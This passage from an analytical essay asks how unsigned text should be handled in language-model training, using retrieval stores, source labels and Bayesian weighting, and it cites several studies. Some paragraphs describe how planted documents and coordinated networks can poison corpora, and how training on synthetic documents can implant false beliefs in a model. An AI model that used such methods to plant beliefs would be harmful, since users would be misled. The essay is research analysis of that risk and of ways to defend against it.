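Two cases can't show how often institutions are right and how often dissenters are. Institutions are probably right in most medical disputes, if only because they can pay for trials. Suppose they are right in 95 out of 100. A model that always sides with them gets 95 right, and one that also reads the dissenters does better only if it can identify the five exceptions. This is a good reason to give institutions extra weight, but a much weaker reason to delete the dissent, because someone has to read the dissenters to discover an exception. The cancer institute settled the laetrile question by testing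 the claim.

### Authority that an institution can lose

An institution deserves extra weight if its claims have been more accurate than other people's, and if it would lose that weight when they stopped being so. It is entrenched if it keeps the weight regardless of accuracy. A rule that checks only provenance tends to entrench institutions, because a newspaper with a correct masthead passes just as easily after a hundred false stories as before.

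A developer could reduce the problem by recording each source's errors on each subject and weighting the source accordingly. The same government may publish excellent rainfall figures and worthless accounts of its own prisons. Weighting by subject matters because, as the Chinese match rates show, state-coordinated text is a small share of the corpus overall but a large share of its text about the Party. Limiting how much of the text about an institution can come from that institution would address the worst of this without affecting the rainfall figures.

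To apply such a limit, a developer needs to know who controls an outlet's editors. Attribution alone doesn't show this, since the BBC and RT are equally easy to identify. State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used, classifies outlets by their funding, ownership and editorial control. But these classifications can change quickly. In 2025 the database moved the agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled, which also changed the category of about nine million archived English pages, including articles written years before.

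## Can unattributed text be labelled or looked up instead of left out?

Instead of discarding unsigned text or training on it as it stands, a developer can put it in a searchable store that the model consults while answering, or keep it in the training corpus with a label that records where it came from. A store works well when somebody knows what to look for. Labelling keeps more of the information that people wouldn't know to search for, but nobody has yet shown that a model trained on labelled text weighs unsigned reports appropriately.

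### Looking text up

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) divided text by legal risk. The low-risk part contained 228 billion tokens of court records, program code, old books, openly licensed papers, Wikipedia and forum posts. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on all or part of this text. They put riskier text, such as recent books, news and private emails, in a store that the models could consult but were never trained on.

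They compared two ways of using the store. The nearest-neighbour method works like this:

1. The trained model processes the stored text. At every token, the program saves a list of numbers that summarises the words so far, together with the token that came next.
2. When the model is writing, the program summarises the new text in the same way and finds the saved entries with the closest numbers.
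3. Each entry votes for the token that followed it. An entry at distance *d* gets a weight proportional to e<sup>−*d*</sup>, so close matches count most.
4. The program mixes the votes with the model's own prediction:

*P*(*y*) = λ *P*<sub>model</sub>(*y*) + (1 − λ) *P*<sub>store</sub>(*y*)

Here *y* is a possible next token, and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In one example, the model had to continue a sentence about a mass breakout in the sixth Harry Potter book. The closest entry came from the fourth book, where a character says he was sent to Azkaban, the wizards' prison. "Azkaban" was also the correct next word in the sentence from the sixth book.

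The passage method is simpler. A search program finds the stored passage whose words best match the text so far and puts it before that text as extra input.

The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 12 tokens. Pythia is a model of similar size whose training text was much less restricted and which has no store.

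| Text to predict | No store | Nearest-neighbour method | Passage method | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 26.0 | 33.7 | 23.0 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 9.1 |
| Mostly copyrighted books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| Office emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Average of all eight sources | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |

On average, the nearest-neighbour method closed 91 percent of the gap to Pythia and the passage method closed 27 percent. The 91 percent figure is a little inflated because the store took the model well past Pythia on news, emails and hospital notes, which offsets weaker results elsewhere. Capping each source at 100 percent lowers the average to 76 percent.

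The tests also made the search easy. Each one used a store of text from the same source as the test text, so the model predicted news using a store of news. With one store for everything, the search would first have to find the right kind of text. These results come from a model trained on only 100 billion of the 228 billion tokens, without Wikipedia, so the store had more to make up for.

Under a named-author rule, the developer would train the model on signed books and journalism and keep forum posts and reviews in the store. Amazon reviews are the closest match in the table to that stored text. On them, the nearest-neighbour method closed 75 percent of the gap and the passage method only 10 percent. Today's chatbots mostly work like the passage method, with retrieved text placed in front of the question. But they are far better at using text they are given than a model with 1.3 billion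 parameters, so 10 percent is probably much too low an estimate for them.

Planted documents can get into either a store or a corpus, but a store has the clear advantage that a developer who finds one there can delete it the same day. Min and colleagues tested deletion with the Harry Potter books. With six of the books in the store, the model's average perplexity on the remaining one was 12.9. Without them it was 16.5, close to the 17.4 it scored with no store. Both methods they tested for using a store were considerably slower than the model alone, and larger stores were slower still.

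### What a search would miss

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a musty smell out of a coat, and a thread in the searchable store says that musty coats often mean a damp wall behind the wardrobe. A model trained on such threads might ask about the wall. A model that can only look them up might recommend vinegar without searching, because the question seems easy to answer.

The nearest-neighbour method partly avoids this problem because it consults the store at every token, without waiting for a question. But it finds an entry only if the model's own summaries place it close to the current text. A model that has never trained on tenants' posts might not place "the coats have gone furry" near "mould". Somewhat encouragingly, Min and colleagues found that the summaries held up better than the model's own predictions when the text was unfamiliar.

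Practical judgement is harder to look up than a fact. Someone who has repaired hundreds of dishwashers has a sense of which fault to check first, but no single post states it. A search that returns five threads provides only five cases. A current model working as an agent could read two hundred threads and count which repair worked most often, but it would have to identify counting as useful and repeat the work for each new question.

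Still, a store can help with modest skills as well as facts. Min and colleagues also tested their model on ten sorting tasks, such as deciding whether a review is favourable. The nearest-neighbour method raised its average score from 57.0 to 71.1, slightly above Pythia's 70.8, and its score on Yelp reviews from 62.8 to 84.5. It is unknown whether the method would also help a model diagnose a faulty boiler. A fair test would give the same repair problems to a model trained on forum threads and to one that can only search them.

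### Labelling the source during training

Labelled text stays in the corpus, so a model can pick up vocabulary and habits from it as well as facts. The simplest use of a label is to let the model cite its training text. For *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) invented biographies, mixed facts about several people into each of 100,000 documents, and gave every document an identifier. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, then trained it to answer questions about half of them with citations.

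On the other half, the model answered 88.8 percent of questions correctly when the identifier had followed every sentence in training. Its first choice of citation was right for 47.3 percent of those correct answers. Putting the identifier only at the start or end of a document mostly failed, unless the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. Repeating the identifier increased the number of training tokens by about 80 percent.

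Random eight-digit identifiers worked nearly as well as ones built from people's surnames, with 39.8 percent of citations correct. A citation doesn't need an author's name, so a post by an unknown person could be cited. But each fact in the experiment appeared in only one document, and all the facts were simple, such as where somebody went to university. In real text, a fact may appear in thousands of documents, and no single document may fully capture a skill.

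To limit the cost, Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. But this would leave no way to trace the unsigned posts in the corpus, which are the ones a worried developer would most want to trace.

Labels can also make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training, then left it off so that the model would also work without it. Their model, with 1.6 billion parameters, averaged 56.7 over ten tests after 160 billion tokens. A model trained without labels averaged 55.7 after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reported a larger saving, with 60 billion labelled tokens matching 100 billion ordinary ones.

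Gao and colleagues found that replacing each site's name with a random string worked just as well, so the labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together and don't have to convey the site's reputation. But when they kept the names of only the most common sites and marked all the others "unknown", the average fell by a few tenths of a point. A difference that small is weak evidence because they trained each version only once, but it suggests that labelling everything unsigned "anonymous" would waste information that a separate number for each site or account would keep.

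A label can help without describing the source if it is specific enough. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found that quality scores and broad labels for topic and format did not speed up learning, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores do help.

A label in front of a question can also change a model's answer. Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7 on CommonsenseQA, the test about ordinary things and places, when the questions had no label. It scored 53.6 with 4chan's address in front of each question and 60.9 with a trivia site's address. The model's training was the same each time, so the label must have affected which knowledge it used.

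It is less clear that a label would stop a model from absorbing false text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then applied such claims in practical tasks and usually defended them in an argument, though it gave up claims that contradicted basic science more easily. Telling the model afterwards that its training had included something false, and that it should rely on common sense, weakened its belief only slightly. The warning wasn't attached to the documents themselves, so this is only indirect evidence that a warning label on unsigned posts might also do less than a developer hoped.

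### Recording text as somebody's claim

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious proposal, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of imitating the people who wrote them. Before training, software would turn every source into one of two kinds of record, a step the paper calls epistemic contextualization. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that somebody said something, where and when.

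Their example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record, that this claim appeared in the society's FAQ in 2025, is true. The model has to estimate separately, from all its records together, whether the Earth is accelerating upwards. If forty people say that a bridge is closed, a closed bridge explains their statements better than forty unconnected mistakes would.

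The design is mainly meant for safety. It treats people's stated goals and lies as evidence about people, which gives the model less reason to copy them. But it would also suit unsigned text, because a developer can record that someone made a claim without vouching for it. Unlike with an ordinary label, the model never trains on the bare claim as if it were a fact. This might avoid the problem that Slocum and colleagues found, though nobody has shown that it does. Bengio and colleagues state what the software must achieve but give no complete algorithm, and turning billions of pages of jokes, quotations and reposts into accurate records would be a very large job.

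They also require that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect. They think such an attack would be difficult, especially against data in this form, but do not analyse it. That is a serious gap for unsigned text, because a network like Pravda can publish so cheaply. A record of what somebody claimed is accurate as long as the claim appeared, so accurate records can still include claims from planted pages.

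Then there is the question of who is speaking. The formal definition says that a communication act records what "a named agent" uttered. Read strictly, an unsigned post has no place in the data. The strict reading is probably not the intended one, since the Flat Earth example names an organisation instead of a person, and an earlier passage uses the form "someone claimed x". But the choice of wording has consequences. Consider three ways to record a forum post saying that a clinic turned patients away:

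- "Someone claimed that the clinic turned patients away." This keeps the claim but loses any sign of whether two such posts have the same writer.
- "The forum claimed that the clinic turned patients away." This supplies a name, but the forum vouches for nothing, and five hundred users become one speaker.
- "Speaker 48213 claimed on this forum in March that the clinic turned patients away." This gives each account a number, so the model can count speakers and learn how accurate each has been.

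The numbered speaker is the best of these, and the earlier experiments with random strings and identifiers suggest that a model can use such numbers. Still, one person with ten accounts would get ten numbers, and most 4chan posts have no account behind them. Software that linked accounts by writing style would reduce the first problem, but it could expose people who opened a second account for good reason. Where a newspaper has published a leak, the record could include both the unnamed source and the editors who checked the documents.

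### Three reports and a denial

A small calculation shows how much these details matter. Suppose that, before reading anything, a model should give a 10 percent chance to the claim that a town's tap water made people ill in May. Three anonymous residents independently report it. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The council denies the claim, and its denial is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, because councils sometimes admit such things.

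The easiest way to combine these is with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 10 percent chance means odds of 1/9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own ratio:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 correspond to a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent.

| What the model has to go on | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The denial and three independent reports | 1.5 | 60% |
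| The denial and two independent reports, one of them copied | 0.5 | 33% |
| The denial and one report, copied twice | 0.17 | 14% |
| The denial only | 0.06 | 5% |

If a rule excludes the reports, the model's estimate falls to 5 percent, below the 10 percent it started with, so it would be better off with no text on the subject than with text from one side. Even the denial may deserve less weight than this estimate gives it. If the council would have denied the story whether or not it was true, the denial is not evidence either way, and the three reports together make the claim 75 percent likely.

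The calculation doesn't use names. Reports from three named residents who all heard the story from one neighbour would justify only 14 percent confidence, while reports from three unnamed people who fell ill separately would justify 60 percent. Names help readers check whether reports are independent and how accurate the same people have been before.

Excluding the reports can still be a smaller mistake than including them. If one person posts the same false story under ten usernames and the model counts them as ten independent witnesses, it will give the story a probability above 99.9 percent. A developer who expects a lot of copying and can't detect it has a decent argument for a strict rule.

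Even a slight suspicion of copying weakens the evidence from three posts. Suppose a resident would post with a 30 percent chance if the claim were true and a 10 percent chance if it were false. If the model also allows, before seeing the posts, a 1 percent chance that any report on this forum comes from a single writer whose post others always copy twice, the probability that the claim is true drops from 60 to 45 percent. If copying and independent posting started out equally likely, it drops to 15 percent. One person posting is much more likely than three people posting separately, so copying quickly becomes the better explanation of three posts. Different symptoms, dates or photographs would count against copying, as would a record showing that the accounts were years old and had nothing else in common. For unsigned text, these may be the most valuable details to preserve.

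### Where the weights come from

In the example, somebody supplied the factor of three, but a trained model would have to learn from its corpus how much to trust each kind of source. There is evidence that models can do this. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model on statements linking the aliases to the people. One random tag marked statements that agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and another marked statements that didn't. When the model later trained on new statements, it learned more from those with the reliable tag. The effect was small, but it was stronger in larger models.

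In that experiment, a tag counted as reliable if its statements agreed with other text in the training data, which the researchers had made sure was accurate. In a real corpus, though, a source may look reliable only because it agrees with whoever wrote most of the text on the subject. Where official accounts dominate, as they do in some Chinese text about the Communist Party, a model could learn that dissenters are usually wrong without anyone having checked.

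Suppose a model has learned in this way to treat an anonymous report as only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true. With the same three reports and the same denial, the odds are

1/9 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.1

which is a probability of about 9 percent. The developer has excluded nothing, yet the answer is much closer to the strict rule's 5 percent than to 60. This bias would also be harder to notice than a rule, because nobody wrote it down.

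Something similar already happens with current retrieval methods. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models pairs of conflicting statements about invented people, places and products, with only the source to help them choose. Every model favoured a statement with any source over one marked as having none. Eleven favoured governments and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. The sources were invented too, so the models can't have been relying on a particular newspaper's record. The researchers think models pick up such preferences from human attitudes in their training text.

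Repetition reversed the models' preference for governments over social media users. When two users each gave the same statement in full, all the models favoured it over a government's, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. The shift was still 30 points when one user's statement appeared twice, but only 6 when both users' names stood above a single copy. A careful reader would do nearly the opposite, giving weight to a second independent witness and none to a second copy.

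Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, it cut the effect of repetition on one small model by 78 percent in contests between governments and social media users. But it also raised the model's preference for governments from 3.4 to 9.1 points when nothing was repeated. So a developer who reduces the effect of repetition may also strengthen the bias towards institutions.

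These models had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, and stronger models may do better. The statements were about neutral details such as birth dates and budgets, which a government usually has no reason to lie about. Schuster and colleagues note that people from marginalised groups can be more credible than an institution on some subjects, and they don't recommend any fixed ranking of sources.

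The tap-water example could test whether labels work. A developer could give a model the three reports and the denial, state the same assumptions about how likely each was, and vary only the labels. The model should answer near 60 percent if the reports come from three separate accounts, whether or not they carry real names, and near 14 percent if one account posted all three. Repeating the test without the assumptions would then show which weights the model had learned for itself.
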